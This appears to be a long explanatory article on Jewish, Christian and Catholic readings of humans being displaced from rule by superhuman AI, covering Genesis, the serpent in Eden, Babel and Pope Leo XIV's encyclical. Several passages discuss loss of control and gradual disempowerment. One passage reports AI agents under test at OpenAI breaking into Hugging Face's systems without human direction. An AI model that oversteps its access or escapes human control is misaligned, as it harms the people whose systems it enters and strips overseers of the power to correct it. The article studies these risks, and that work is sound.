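# Theological readings of humans displaced from rule by superhuman AI

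## Human rule in Genesis and how AI could reverse it

Jews, Christians and Muslims have long taught that God put humans in charge of the other creatures on earth. Theologians, clergy and some technologists now ask what becomes of that teaching if artificial intelligence (AI) grows better than people at running things. Humans could then come under the direction of something they had made. In considering this reversal, these writers draw on the serpent in Eden, the Tower of Babel, the Jewish legend of the golem, and the Qur'an's account of a trust that humans accepted. They disagree about who would take over, whether humans would have agreed to it, and what humans would have lost, and a few would welcome the change.

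### An office held under God

The Jewish and Christian arguments start from Genesis 1:26-28, which follows God's creation of the animals. In the translation by the Old Testament scholar Middleton (1994) in *The Liberating Image?*, God proposes to make humanity "in our image, according to our likeness" and to let them rule the fish, the birds, the livestock, all the earth and everything that moves on it. God creates them, male and female, blesses them, and tells them to increase, fill the earth, subdue it and rule over its living things. English Bibles traditionally call this rule "dominion".

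Dominion in Genesis is a delegated power, which God grants to humans and whose scope he specifies. Middleton describes it as a "royal function or office", which makes its holder a vice-regent, who rules under a higher ruler and answers to that ruler. *Image of God* (Middleton, 2015) explains that certain kings in Egypt and Mesopotamia bore the title "image" of a god, meaning that the god governed the country through them. Genesis gives the title to everyone, so ordinary people hold the office in common, and the list of things they may rule does not include one another.

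That leaves three ranks: God, then humans, then the other creatures. Psalm 8 has the same order, placing humans a little lower than God or the angels, and animals under human feet. Hezekiah ben Manoah, a medieval French rabbi, wrote that we rule the other creatures in the same way that God rules us (*Chizkuni, Genesis.1.26.4*, on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts). He also asked what "all the earth" adds to a list that already includes fish, birds and cattle, and concluded that it covers whatever the list leaves out, such as spirits, demons and the lights in the sky.

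Machines are also missing from the list in Genesis of what humans rule, but American evangelical leaders placed them under human rule in a 2019 statement of principles on AI. The signatories counted "any form of technology" as part of creation, and denied that anyone should use it to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone (Christianity Today, 2019). The Southern Baptist ethics commission, the ERLC, lists that denial under the first of the statement's twelve articles, on the image of God.

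Human rule is conditional, at least in the rabbinic reading, which draws on the close resemblance between the Hebrew word for "they shall rule" and a word for going down. In Genesis Rabbah, a collection of rabbinic commentary from late antiquity excerpted in Sefaria's *Dominion vs. Stewardship*, humans will rule if they act in God's image and go down if they do not. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, wrote that the unworthy man sinks below the animals, "and the beast will rule over him", in a note included in Sefaria's *Some Jewish Texts on Gen 1:26-30*. The idea that humans could be ruled by those they once ruled is therefore very old, and in this version the reversal is entirely their own fault.

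The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides thought the words in Genesis about human rule described the nature God gave to humans, not their purpose. If he was right, people who stopped ruling would lose something natural to them but not the purpose of their existence. This distinction matters a good deal in judging how bad displacement would be.

Critics also object that the language of ruling and subduing invites people to wreck the earth and dominate each other. Middleton takes this objection seriously, but answers that human rule should be modeled on God's own conduct in Genesis 1, where God creates without violence and shares power with creatures. On this reading, humans who plunder the earth violate their role as God's vice-regents.

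Theologians also disagree about what the "image of God" is, and there are three main readings. On the substantive reading, it is a capacity that sets humans apart from animals, usually reason. On the relational reading, it lies in humans' relationships with God and with each other. On the functional reading, it consists in ruling creation on God's behalf. Displacement by AI poses the greatest challenge to the functional reading because it threatens human rule itself, though there are several views on whether the image would survive.

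### What a reversal would be

In a reversal, something from the lowest rank would come to direct humans, the rank above it, while God's place would not change. Humans would build a system that eventually made decisions for them, and they would comply. "Displacement" here means that humans cease to govern the world and become subject to AI, or to institutions that AI runs. "Superhuman" AI is AI that outperforms people at most of the tasks involved in running societies.

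AI could displace humans from rule without an uprising. The theologian Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects that artificial minds might rise "with our blessing and cooperation", because handing decisions to a competent system is convenient and people seldom give up a convenience. He also gives up the easiest objection, that a machine would govern badly. Humans have made animals suffer on an industrial scale and are heating the atmosphere, and he thinks an AI could in theory look after creation better than they have. Anyone who still thinks the reversal would be wrong needs a reason that holds even if the AI governs well.

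Being outperformed by AI is different from losing authority to it, though people often confuse the two. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day. Mathematicians have good reason to feel outdone, but nobody lost any authority as a result.

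Depending on AI is different from being ruled by it. Anthropic is a fair example of dependence, though people there still decide what the company does. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its conclusions: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain. A company in that position could stop using its models, but it would lose much of its speed. Outsiders can't easily check how much, because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

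A system governs people when its decisions bind them and they have no practical way to overrule it. The examples from 2026 are small. Dorobantu had already listed the amount a person can borrow from a bank among the things that algorithms mostly govern, and that practice is older than today's models. If a scoring model refuses someone a loan in 2026, she has to live with the decision even if she disagrees with the reasoning. But the model governs her in one matter, and other humans have authority over it, because the bank chose the model and can replace it, and lawmakers can regulate the bank. It is hard to find a system that no human has authority over.

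In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation alone does not disempower people, as long as they keep real decision rights, have something to replace the system with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. On that view, dependence turns into being governed when people can no longer realistically take the power back, and a society could pass that point without noticing at the time.

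### Usurpation, abdication and overreach

Theologians have a further question, which is what kind of wrong a displacement would be. Three descriptions recur.

*Usurpation* is displacement in which the new ruler takes a place that was not given to it. The verb "usurp" appears in the 2019 evangelical statement, but there it describes what technology might be used to do, so the usurper could be either the technology or the person using it.

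*Abdication* is displacement in which humans hand over the rule entrusted to them. They can delegate work without abdicating, as a king does with a treasurer or a farmer with a ploughing ox, but they abdicate when they stop overseeing it. The charge is serious because a vice-regent holds the office for someone else and has no obvious right to give it away.

*Overreach* is displacement that humans bring on themselves by grasping at power beyond their place, as at Babel, where the builders wanted a tower that reached heaven.

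The same events can fit all three. Suppose a city council spends eleven weeks a year arguing over the budget, so it buys an AI system to write the first draft. The drafts are good, the city's debt falls, and in the third year the council votes that each draft will take effect unless two thirds of the members object within ten days. The finance office has little left to do and shrinks from forty people to three. In the sixth year the system closes the public swimming pool. The council wants to reopen it, but the pool stays closed because no one at city hall can now work out what else would have to change, the system projects a deficit for every alternative the members propose, and the city's lenders will accept only the system's budget.

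One councillor calls this usurpation and points to the sixth year. The council bought a drafting tool and later voted for a quicker procedure, but it never voted for a ruler. The system, or the firm that sells it, now has a power to decide that no one meant to give it.

Her colleague thinks that is too lenient on the council. For him, the third year matters most, when the members gave up a duty because it was tiresome and then dismissed the only staff who could have helped them resume it. He calls this abdication, since the system took nothing from them.

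A priest in the public gallery would trace the problem further back, to why the council bought the AI system. The council wanted a budget no one could dispute, in a city that would never again have to choose between a pool and a bus route. No council has that much control over the future. By using the AI to seek that control, this council put itself under the AI's rule, which the priest would call overreach.

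None of them disputes the events, but they disagree about when the wrong happened, who did it and therefore how to remedy it. The first councillor would cancel the contract. Her colleague would rehire the finance office and sit through the eleven weeks. The priest expects both remedies to fail if the council still wants what it wanted, because it will buy another system. They also differ over consent, which is missing in the first account, plain in the second and partial in the priest's, where the council consented to the ambition but not to where it led. A resident who likes the lower debt may deny that any wrong took place.

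The analogy fails in one respect. A city's voters could change its charter to make the system's authority lawful, but if human rule is a grant from God, no human vote can amend it. Even a unanimous and well-informed decision to hand the earth to an AI might then be void. This claim is stronger than any secular theory of consent would make, and it depends entirely on the grant being real.

### Two secular terms, and AI in late 2026

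Secular writing about AI risk uses the term *loss of control*. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, was writing about an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, with no human directing the individual steps.

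*Gradual disempowerment* is the worry that AI will replace human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state step by step, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the published case for it in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and stress that it doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or an AI that seeks power.

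Loss of control resembles usurpation and gradual disempowerment resembles abdication, but the match is loose because a gradual loss can arguably be usurpation too. The city lost its pool gradually, and the councillor who called that usurpation had a reasonable case.

AI in late 2026 is not yet superhuman across most of the work of running a society. But it has come a long way since Dorobantu wrote. Human-level AI was then a hypothesis, and he cited a 2014 survey in which experts gave it even odds of arriving by the 2040s. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

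AI's gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes human testers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, and the updated one shows some abilities still improving exponentially. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a city should keep its swimming pool is more like these tasks than like writing software.

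## The serpent in Eden: humans obeying a creature they were meant to rule

In Genesis 1, God gives humans rule over the animals, and in Genesis 3 they follow the advice of one. Most Christians remember Genesis 3 as a story about disobedience. It is, but some commentators, from the fourth century onward, have also read it as a story about rank, in which humans deferred to a creature they were meant to rule. This reading is not especially well known. The blogger dr2mccoy (2026) writes in *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* that he or she missed it until a pastor mentioned it in passing, and then found echoes of it in the scholarly commentaries.

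### The story step by step

Genesis 3:1 introduces the serpent as the craftiest of the wild animals that God had made. Ansell (2001), in *The Call of Wisdom/The Voice of the Serpent*, points out that Genesis 1:26 and 1:28 put the creatures that move along the ground, which clearly include the serpent, under human rule.

Adam has also named the animals by this point. In his fourth-century sermons, *Homilies on Genesis*, Chrysostom compared this to a master giving new names to slaves he has bought, and he counted snakes among the animals that accepted their names. Hess, in *The roles of the woman and the man in Genesis 3*, doubts that naming is an act of mastery. He thinks it shows discernment, because Adam has to see what each creature is like. In that case Adam would have known that the serpent was shrewd, but the woman, whom God made afterwards, perhaps would not. On either reading, Genesis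 1:28 is enough to establish that the serpent ranks below humans.

The serpent begins by asking whether God really forbade the man and woman every tree in the garden. God had allowed them every tree but one. Hess compares the wording and finds that the serpent has inserted a "not" into God's permission. The woman corrects this, but loosely. She drops God's emphasis on how freely they may eat, identifies the forbidden tree only by its position, adds that they may not touch it, and softens God's warning that they will surely die. The serpent then restores God's emphatic phrase to deny it, telling her that they will not surely die and that God knows the fruit will make them like him, knowing good and evil.

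Eve now has two accounts of the tree, one from God and one from an animal. She judges the fruit good to eat and desirable for gaining wisdom, eats some, and gives some to her husband, who is with her and has said nothing.

John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Reformer, thought that the difference in rank made the couple's obedience to the serpent worse. In the commentary printed with *The Fall*, on the online Christian library CCEL, he argues that the sight of any animal should have reminded them of God's authority and generosity, since God had put all animals under human control. Yet they let "one of their own slaves" lead them into rebellion, and subjected themselves to a serpent they should have punished. Chrysostom makes the same complaint to Eve, asking whether her adviser even shared her nature and pointing out that it was one of the servants under her authority.

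According to the New Testament scholar G. K. Beale, the command in Genesis 1:28 to subdue and rule obliged Adam to judge and kill the serpent, but the serpent instead "ended up ruling over Adam and Eve by persuading them with deceptive words". Andy Naselli quotes Beale in Christ Over All's *The Deceitful Snake in Genesis 3*, an extract from a 2020 book.

Genesis 1 puts the animals under human rule, and in Genesis 3 the humans act on the serpent's word. The reading that the story inverts this order rests on those two passages, which leave open whether acting on an animal's word amounts to living under its rule.

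### What God's sentences restore

God questions the man, who blames the woman, and then the woman, who blames the serpent. He asks the serpent nothing and sentences it first, to crawl on its belly and eat dust (3:14). Calvin supposed that snakes had always crawled, and that God was thrusting this one "back into his proper rank" after it had dared to rise against the human God had appointed to rule. Ansell also thinks the crawling was not new, and that God was putting the serpent in its place because Adam and Eve had failed to.

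In Genesis 3:15 God sets enmity between the serpent's offspring and the woman's, who will strike its head while it strikes their heel. Calvin found "some remains of dominion" in this, because the humans fight from above. But this dominion is poorer than the one in Eden, where Chrysostom believed that no wild beast frightened anyone and all of them recognized human direction. After God's judgment, Ansell notes, humans can keep the serpent in its place only through violence and suffering. The soil also becomes harder to manage. God had told humans to subdue the earth, but in 3:17-19 it grows thorns, and they must sweat for their bread until they return to the ground as dust.

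In sentencing the woman, God tells her that her husband will rule over her (3:16), although Genesis 1 had given neither of them rule over the other. Chrysostom saw this as a change. He has God say that he made her equal in esteem to her husband and gave them both control of everything, and then add, "since you did not know how to rule, learn well how to be ruled". On this reading, the woman loses her equality with her husband because she misused her authority over the serpent. Calvin thought that she had always been subject to her husband, though gently, and that God now cast her into servitude. Hess reads the verse as a description of life after Eden rather than a command, and he finds no explicit justification for male domination in the chapter. If he is right, the husband's rule over his wife is part of the damage done by their disobedience.

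### Does the inversion hold?

Some readers find a longer chain of authority in the chapter, running from God to man to woman to animal, and think all of it is reversed. The animal directs the woman, the woman directs the man, and nobody listens to God. According to the note on 3:1 in Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible*, Satan bypassed the man and tempted the woman to usurp his authority. Chrysostom also accuses Adam of having "inverted the proper order" by following his wife, as though a head had followed its body, though this fits poorly with his remark that God made them equals.

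Others deny that the chain exists. Christianity Today's *Women's Ordination Begins in Genesis 1-3* reports the argument of a writer named Witt that Genesis 1 describes men and women as equals who share stewardship, with no hierarchy between them. A supporter of women's ordination might be expected to read it that way, so Faithroot's *Fall and Judgement* is better evidence. It comes from a believer in distinct roles for men and women in marriage and church leadership who still warns against a rigid chain. Men and women rule the animals together in Genesis 1, and in 3:6 the man is standing next to his wife the whole time. The objection is good, but it removes only the step between man and woman. The comparison with AI still holds because it requires only that animals rank below both.

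A more serious difficulty is that the serpent never gives an order. Ansell observes that it doesn't even suggest eating the fruit. It asks a question and makes some claims, one of which God confirms in 3:22, when he says that the man has become "like one of us, knowing good and evil." The Hebrew word that most English Bibles translate as "crafty" often means "prudent" in Proverbs. Ansell thinks that the couple could have learned something from the serpent if they had weighed its words in the light of God's, and that their mistake was to treat a creature as a source of truth independent of God. He compares this to God's rebuke of Adam for listening to his wife, which is no reason for husbands to distrust their wives.

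The serpent did not govern Adam and Eve, because nothing it said bound them, and they could have chosen not to trust it. Beale would answer that it ruled by persuading, but that stretches the word "rule" a long way, since by the same principle a salesman governs every customer he persuades. Chrysostom has no doubt that the couple inverted the ranks, but he insists that they were free: Adam says that his wife gave him the fruit, Eve says that the serpent deceived her, and neither claims to have been forced.

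Ansell's account of the mistake has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on the advice being bad. On this account, people can be wrong to give a creature the last word even when it is right, so critics have a reason to object even to Dorobantu's competent AI. That reason will persuade only those who think God has already spoken on the matter. Eve had an explicit command about one tree, but people have no such command about matters like a city budget.

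Genesis 3 never mentions Satan. Naselli concedes that many commentators stress this, but he argues from later books, especially Romans 16:20 and Revelation 12:9, that the snake must be Satan. A fallen angel is not one of the beasts that humans were told to rule in Genesis 1:28, and on the usual view angels outrank humans. If Satan was speaking, Adam and Eve gave in to a superior, and the order of rank was not inverted.

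Calvin admitted that Genesis 3 alone shows only that a serpent deceived Adam and Eve, but he drew on other parts of the Bible to argue that the devil used the animal as his instrument. Even on this reading, Eve saw no devil and took the serpent for a domestic animal, so she was still deferring to a creature she had every right to dismiss. Ansell, by contrast, finds no biblical evidence that Satan fell before Adam and Eve did. In his view, the serpent stands for a part of creation that was good but became the first victim of human evil. He thinks it turned into what the Bible later calls Satan because humans had misused it.

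Which of these views we take affects what kind of wrong the story describes. If the serpent was Satan, he was a usurper, and the biblical scholar Kline, whom dr2mccoy quotes, describes the woman as yielding to Satan's "usurped authority". If it was a snake, nobody took the couple's rule from them, so abdication is the better word. In either case they also overreached, because they wanted to be like God.

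Whether the serpent was Satan or only an animal also affects whether anyone came to rule over humans after the Fall. Calvin held that Satan has held people captive ever since, and that this is why the Bible calls him the prince of the world. If the serpent was only a snake, it gained no power and was condemned to eat dust. It is hard to read the serpent as both ranking below humans and later ruling them, and Calvin does so only by making the animal the devil's instrument.

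The fall matters less outside Christianity. According to Azbyka's *Theological Issues*, Jews have seen it as one of many human failures to live within the covenant, rather than as a cataclysm in human history. Rashi's warning that the beast will rule over the unworthy man applies to any generation.

### AI as the serpent

Few published works apply the story to AI, and most of those are for general readers. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, calls AI "the new serpent in our modern garden" and describes it as seducing people with convenience, prediction and control. Bible Blog's *You Will Be Like God, Knowing* treats the serpent's promise as a product brief for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI capable in every domain. Good Faith Media's *AI and the Ancient Quest to be Like God* likens AI to Eden's temptation to near-limitless knowledge. The Faraday Institute's *Genesis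 3 Artificial Intelligence the Fall and Future Hope*, a resource for churches, connects Adam and Eve's hiding and blaming with social media, fake news and pornography. All four comparisons are about temptation and have little to do with rank.

*Tools, Not Taskmasters*, a Substack essay by pastormiles, who builds AI products, centers on rank. It argues that authority should run from God through humans to creation, and that the serpent began to reverse this order without violence, by redirecting the couple's trust. The essay judges any use of AI by whether it helps people exercise dominion over creation or gives dominion over people to a system or whoever controls it. A pastor's use of AI to research a sermon passes this test, while software that scores people's behavior and allocates access accordingly fails. Pastormiles thinks that AI has no will of its own, so any domination has to come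 from the people who design and deploy it, which gives AI roughly the role Calvin gave the serpent, as a mouthpiece for someone else.

The serpent resembles AI in one limited respect. In both cases people take advice from something that ranks below them but seems cleverer than they are, on a question that is theirs to decide. Calvin supposed that Eve listened more eagerly because she found a talking animal extraordinary, and many people reacted similarly to their first conversation with a chatbot. The city council that bought budgeting software was in Eve's position for two years, while it could still throw out every draft. In the third year it let the drafts take effect by default, and Genesis 3 has much less to offer on that situation. The serpent speaks twice, is gone from the story after 3:15, and, if it was only a snake, never acquires that kind of power.

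Humans didn't make the serpent. Eve was not responsible for its cleverness or its presence in the garden, whereas people who build an AI and then defer to it are responsible for both the AI and the deference. Ansell's discussion of idols is closer to the AI case. In his account, people give their allegiance to a created thing that should have been in their care, and it gains the power over them that God meant them to have over it. His modern examples include nationalism and consumerism, which are at least human products.

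### Humans as the creation that rebelled

*Rebellious Creation* (Spencer, 2025) casts the story differently, with humans in God's role and AI in humanity's. Spencer wrote it for Theos, a Christian think tank, in response to a radio program on which Joanna Shields, who had held senior roles at Google and Facebook, worried that an AI might become malevolent and decide to do something other than what its makers had programmed. Spencer wasn't sure he had heard a better summary of the opening of Genesis for a long time. In his reading, a maker who exists on another plane creates something good and gives it work to do, but the creature becomes confident in its own intelligence and does what it likes. He imagines a cocksure young AI demanding proof that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, ever existed.

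The biblical scholar Kennedy also puts humans at the bottom of the story's hierarchy. In Kennedy's theory, which Hess describes and rejects, God stands for the king of Judah, the couple for his peasants, and the serpent for attempts to educate them into revolt. The story's purpose, on this theory, is to justify keeping the peasants under control.

Spencer's version, in which AI is Adam, fits better than the serpent in one way, because humans really would have made the thing that turned on them. It also shifts the blame from humans, who are at fault for deferring to the serpent and can stop, to the AI, which has disobeyed. The question is then whether its makers can do anything about that. Spencer thought such an AI unlikely some eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Shields had described something like that break-in, whether or not those agents were malevolent.

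Spencer's comparison is flawed because God never loses his authority to Adam in Genesis 3. He finds the couple, questions and sentences them, makes them clothes, and puts them out of the garden, with cherubim and a flaming sword to guard the way back. Spencer wonders whether humans would treat a rebellious AI as graciously as God treated the couple, but humans could make that choice only while they were still in charge.

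## The Tower of Babel in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

The story of the Tower of Babel (Genesis 11:1-9) is easier to apply to AI than the story of Eve and the serpent, because in it people lose control of something they built themselves. Pope Leo XIV opened his 2026 encyclical on AI, a formal letter setting out church teaching, with the Babel story. Evangelicals campaigning against superintelligence have used it too.

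### How the builders lose control

At the start of the story, everyone speaks one language. The people settle on a plain in Shinar, in Mesopotamia, where they bake bricks and start building a city and a tower with its top in the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and fear being scattered across the earth. God comes down to look. He says that they are one people with one language, that this is only the beginning, and that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them. He confuses their speech so that they cannot understand each other, and scatters them, and they stop building the city.

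The narrator of Genesis never explains what was wrong with the project at Babel. A writer for OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, points out that the tower's height can't have troubled God much, because he had to come down to see it. Readers have offered explanations for over two thousand years, most often that the builders were proud. On that reading, God punishes the builders by taking control away from them.

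Some rabbinic readings place more of the loss in the building project itself. The privacy specialists Polonetsky and Tene (2026), in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, retell a legend in which the tower is so tall that a brick takes a year to reach the top. The builders, who by then are serving the tower, weep when a brick falls but carry on working when a man does. In another legend, from Genesis Rabbah, after God has confused the languages, a builder asks for an axe, is handed a shovel, and attacks the man who gave it to him.

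Polonetsky and Tene connect the shovel with what they consider the most underrated risk of building machines more capable than people. AI could design and run markets and infrastructure that work efficiently but that no human can follow. People can't govern, correct or meaningfully consent to a world they don't understand. The council with the closed swimming pool had roughly this problem by the sixth year. Nobody would have to inflict this lack of understanding on people as a curse, since it would be a side effect of their own ambition.

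But the Babel comparison leaves out the most important part of displacement, which is that an AI-run economy could keep working well after its builders had stopped understanding it. In Genesis, work stops once the builders no longer understand each other, and they leave behind an unfinished city that has no power over them.

### Babel and Jerusalem

According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the Leo XIII encyclical that began modern Catholic teaching on society and the economy. The Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May.

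Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes Babel as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". Its builders planned it without reference to God. They got rid of their differences to gain security and a name for themselves, and ended up unable to talk to each other. His alternative is the Book of Nehemiah, set after the Jews' exile in Babylon. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, asks the king's permission to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem, then gives each family its own stretch of wall. Leo approves of how Nehemiah listens and coordinates rather than imposing solutions from above, and says the people recover a common language that leaves room for their differences.

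The choice between the two cities concerns how people build, not whether they accept technology, which Leo counts among the talents that God entrusts to them. He warns of a "Babel syndrome", in which people sacrifice the weak for the sake of profit, flatten their differences, and pretend that one language, "even a digital one", can turn everything about a person into data.

Behind the syndrome is what Leo, following his predecessor Francis, calls the *technocratic paradigm*. He defines it as the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions. People adopt a technology as a means to some end. Then they start judging other things by how well they suit the technology, until whatever it can't measure looks dispensable. The council's budget system can project a deficit to the dollar, but it has no entry for what a pool is for, and after a few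 years of arguing from its projections the council may not have one either. (The French thinker Jacques Ellul described something similar under the name "technique".)

Leo adds that states once steered most innovation, but the companies that now control platforms, data and computing power set the terms on which everyone else takes part. Some of these companies have more resources than many governments. He ends the chapter on AI with Augustine, the fifth-century bishop who wrote that love of self had built one city and love of God another. Leo concludes that the building of Babel or Jerusalem begins in each person's heart.

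Later in the letter, Leo stretches the image of Babel to include rival empires, local wars and a race to develop ever more powerful technologies. This fits Genesis less well, because the builders there cooperate perfectly, and their cooperation is what worries God. A world with several competing AI developers has many dangers, but it is not obviously at risk of moving in a single direction.

### What was wrong with Babel?

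Some biblical scholars think the story is not about pride at all. Hiebert (2007), in *The Tower of Babel and the Origin of the World's Cultures*, argues that it explains why the world has many languages and peoples, and that God punishes nobody in it. The Christian Century's *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?* sets out his evidence. The builders abandon a city, and the tower is not the central element. A "top in the heavens" was a Near Eastern idiom for impressive height and did not imply an attack on God. The Hebrew verb translated as "confuse" literally means "mix", as in a recipe. On this account, God wanted cultural difference from the beginning.

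In *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*, Middleton (2022) notes that Hiebert challenged practically every earlier reading. But the Old Testament scholar Walter Brueggemann told The Christian Century that Hiebert was on the right track, and Richard Elliott Friedman, who had taught the story for 31 years as an account of why languages and peoples spread out, doesn't think it is about arrogance either. Ron Hendel, who wrote a commentary on Genesis, was unconvinced. He hears in God's "Look, they are one people" an echo of what God says before expelling Adam and Eve, and he sees God systematically undoing everything the builders set out to do. Hiebert thinks the word "look" merely introduces a description. I would not rest much on one Hebrew interjection, but Hendel's second point is harder to answer, because the builders fear being scattered and God scatters them.

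The dispute bears on human rule because God's charge in Genesis 1:28 includes filling the earth. The medieval commentator Nachmanides, whom Polonetsky and Tene cite, thought Babel reversed that blessing, since people who crowd into one city don't fill the earth. On his view, the builders neglected part of the office God had given them. The Old Testament scholar John Walton, writing in Christianity Today, reads the words about filling the earth as permission without limit, and sees nothing wrong with wanting a legacy or to stay near family.

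If Hiebert and Walton are right, Genesis 11 doesn't support Leo's charge of overreach, though other parts of the Bible could. His complaint about uniformity becomes even stronger, because God would then have favored variety from the start. Leo himself is ambivalent about variety, since he treats the scattering as the project's failure but calls a plurality of voices a resource three paragraphs later.

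Babel can also be read politically. Jonathan Sacks, the late British rabbi, saw it as the Bible's first critique of empire, of one order that tries to absorb everyone else. According to Bible Odyssey's *The Tower of Babel*, the story was probably added to Genesis after the exile. If so, its first readers belonged to a people who had lost self-rule when Babylon conquered and deported them.

Chopra-McGowan (2026), in *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I.*, makes a similar argument against Leo. She teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University and wrote the piece for the Jesuit magazine America. Leo treats the builders as people who forgot where their power came from. But in Genesis 11:6 God treats their power as real. He says that nothing will be impossible for them, and he acts because he believes it. In Genesis 3 he had kept immortality from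 humans, and here he takes away a shared language, another power he didn't want them to have. She adds that a world with one language is "governable". When all information flows through the same systems, whoever runs them can monitor, predict and control everyone else.

Her reading suits the AI case better than Leo's does, because a warning against concentrated power gains force as the machines work better. A warning against pride has little force if the machines work, as they clearly do by late 2026.

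Chopra-McGowan is equally critical of Nehemiah. In the last chapter of his book, he boasts of beating men and pulling out their hair for marrying foreign women. He manages imperial resources, organizes labor and enforces compliance, and his wall keeps people out as well as in. She grants that an encyclical is not biblical scholarship and can choose what to emphasize, but she objects that Leo's letter warns against centralized control while leaving out the parts of the story that involve it.

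Another difficulty is that Nehemiah rebuilt Jerusalem with the permission of a Persian king, who still ruled the city when he finished. The people in the story share work and responsibility under a ruler they hadn't chosen. Their example may be more useful to people who have already lost their rule over the world than to people hoping to keep it.

Arruñada (2026), in *Babel Without Jerusalem*, accepts the biblical choice between Babel and Jerusalem but objects that Leo spends nearly the whole letter warning against Babel and says very little about how to rebuild Jerusalem. This objection is a little harsh, since Leo makes practical demands about credit, hiring and weapons, though they mostly limit what people may build.

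### The owners as usurpers

Leo fears usurpation mainly by small groups of people with money, expertise and data, who will steer economies and elections to their own advantage. He thinks *alignment*, which means making AI act in accordance with human values, is not enough if the people who control AI also choose the values, because their moral vision would become the "invisible infrastructure" of the AI systems. "A more moral AI is not enough if that morality is determined by a ...", he writes. He asks for open debate about the ethical frameworks and for politics capable of slowing things down.

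This is usurpation in the strict sense, and Leo wants to discredit the assumption that technical power confers a right to govern. He also blames those who let it happen. He asks for a political system that "does not abdicate its responsibility", and says that officials lose political responsibility as well as compassion when they let an algorithm decide who is worthy of something and no one answers for its judgment. The pride of Babel, which is overreach, lies behind both the companies' usurpation and the governments' abdication.

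The AI itself could hardly be a usurper on Leo's account, because usurping is a wrong and AI can't do wrong. He says AI has no body, feels neither joy nor pain, and doesn't know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. It has no conscience, can't bear responsibility for consequences, and doesn't understand what it produces. By understanding he means the kind that comes from living among other people, so an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't refute him. He also says, sensibly, that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

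One passage goes further and treats technology itself as something that could dominate humanity. Leo says that AI needs disarming, a strong word that he told his audience at the Vatican he had chosen deliberately, according to WNYC's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity*. Disarming AI means freeing it from the race for commercial and geopolitical dominance, and also preventing technology "from dominating humanity". Leo returns to monopolies in the next sentence, but he then describes AI as an environment that already surrounds us, and an environment can confine people without anyone intending it.

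Leo's insistence that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed" does not settle whether AI may displace humans from rule. It comes at the end of a discussion of transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to enhance human beings or move beyond them. Leo has already conceded that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. He explains that people must not abandon their capacity for relationship and love, which they could keep even if they had no say in how the world runs.

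Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, thinks the encyclical's response to the secular apocalypses of AI culture is one of its central threads, which may be why Leo says so little about machines taking over. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to say more, which is that in all the wars and revolutions of the past, no being more capable than humans had ever threatened their power to decide. Leo's account of private power is good, but the people it criticizes are of a kind that popes have been criticizing since at least 1891.

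### Rule without understanding

A system can displace human rule without understanding anything in Leo's sense. The council's software led to the pool's closure without wanting to govern a city or knowing what swimming is.

Leo observes that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them. They set up a framework in which the intelligence grows, and even they don't know its internal workings. This supplies most of the premises for a conclusion he doesn't draw, that the owners may fail to impose their moral vision on anyone because they can't be sure of imposing it on the AI. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face suggests as much. Leo mostly fears that the wrong people will control obedient machines, so his encyclical has less to offer on machines that disobey.

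Leo wants human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", always to guide technical innovation and set its limits. He argues that moral judgment can't be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another person. This gives him a reply to Dorobantu's AI that looks after creation better than humans have. A vice-regent answers to a higher ruler, and a thing without a conscience can't answer to anyone. Such an AI could displace humans from the office of vice-regent, but it couldn't hold that office itself, however well it cared for creation.

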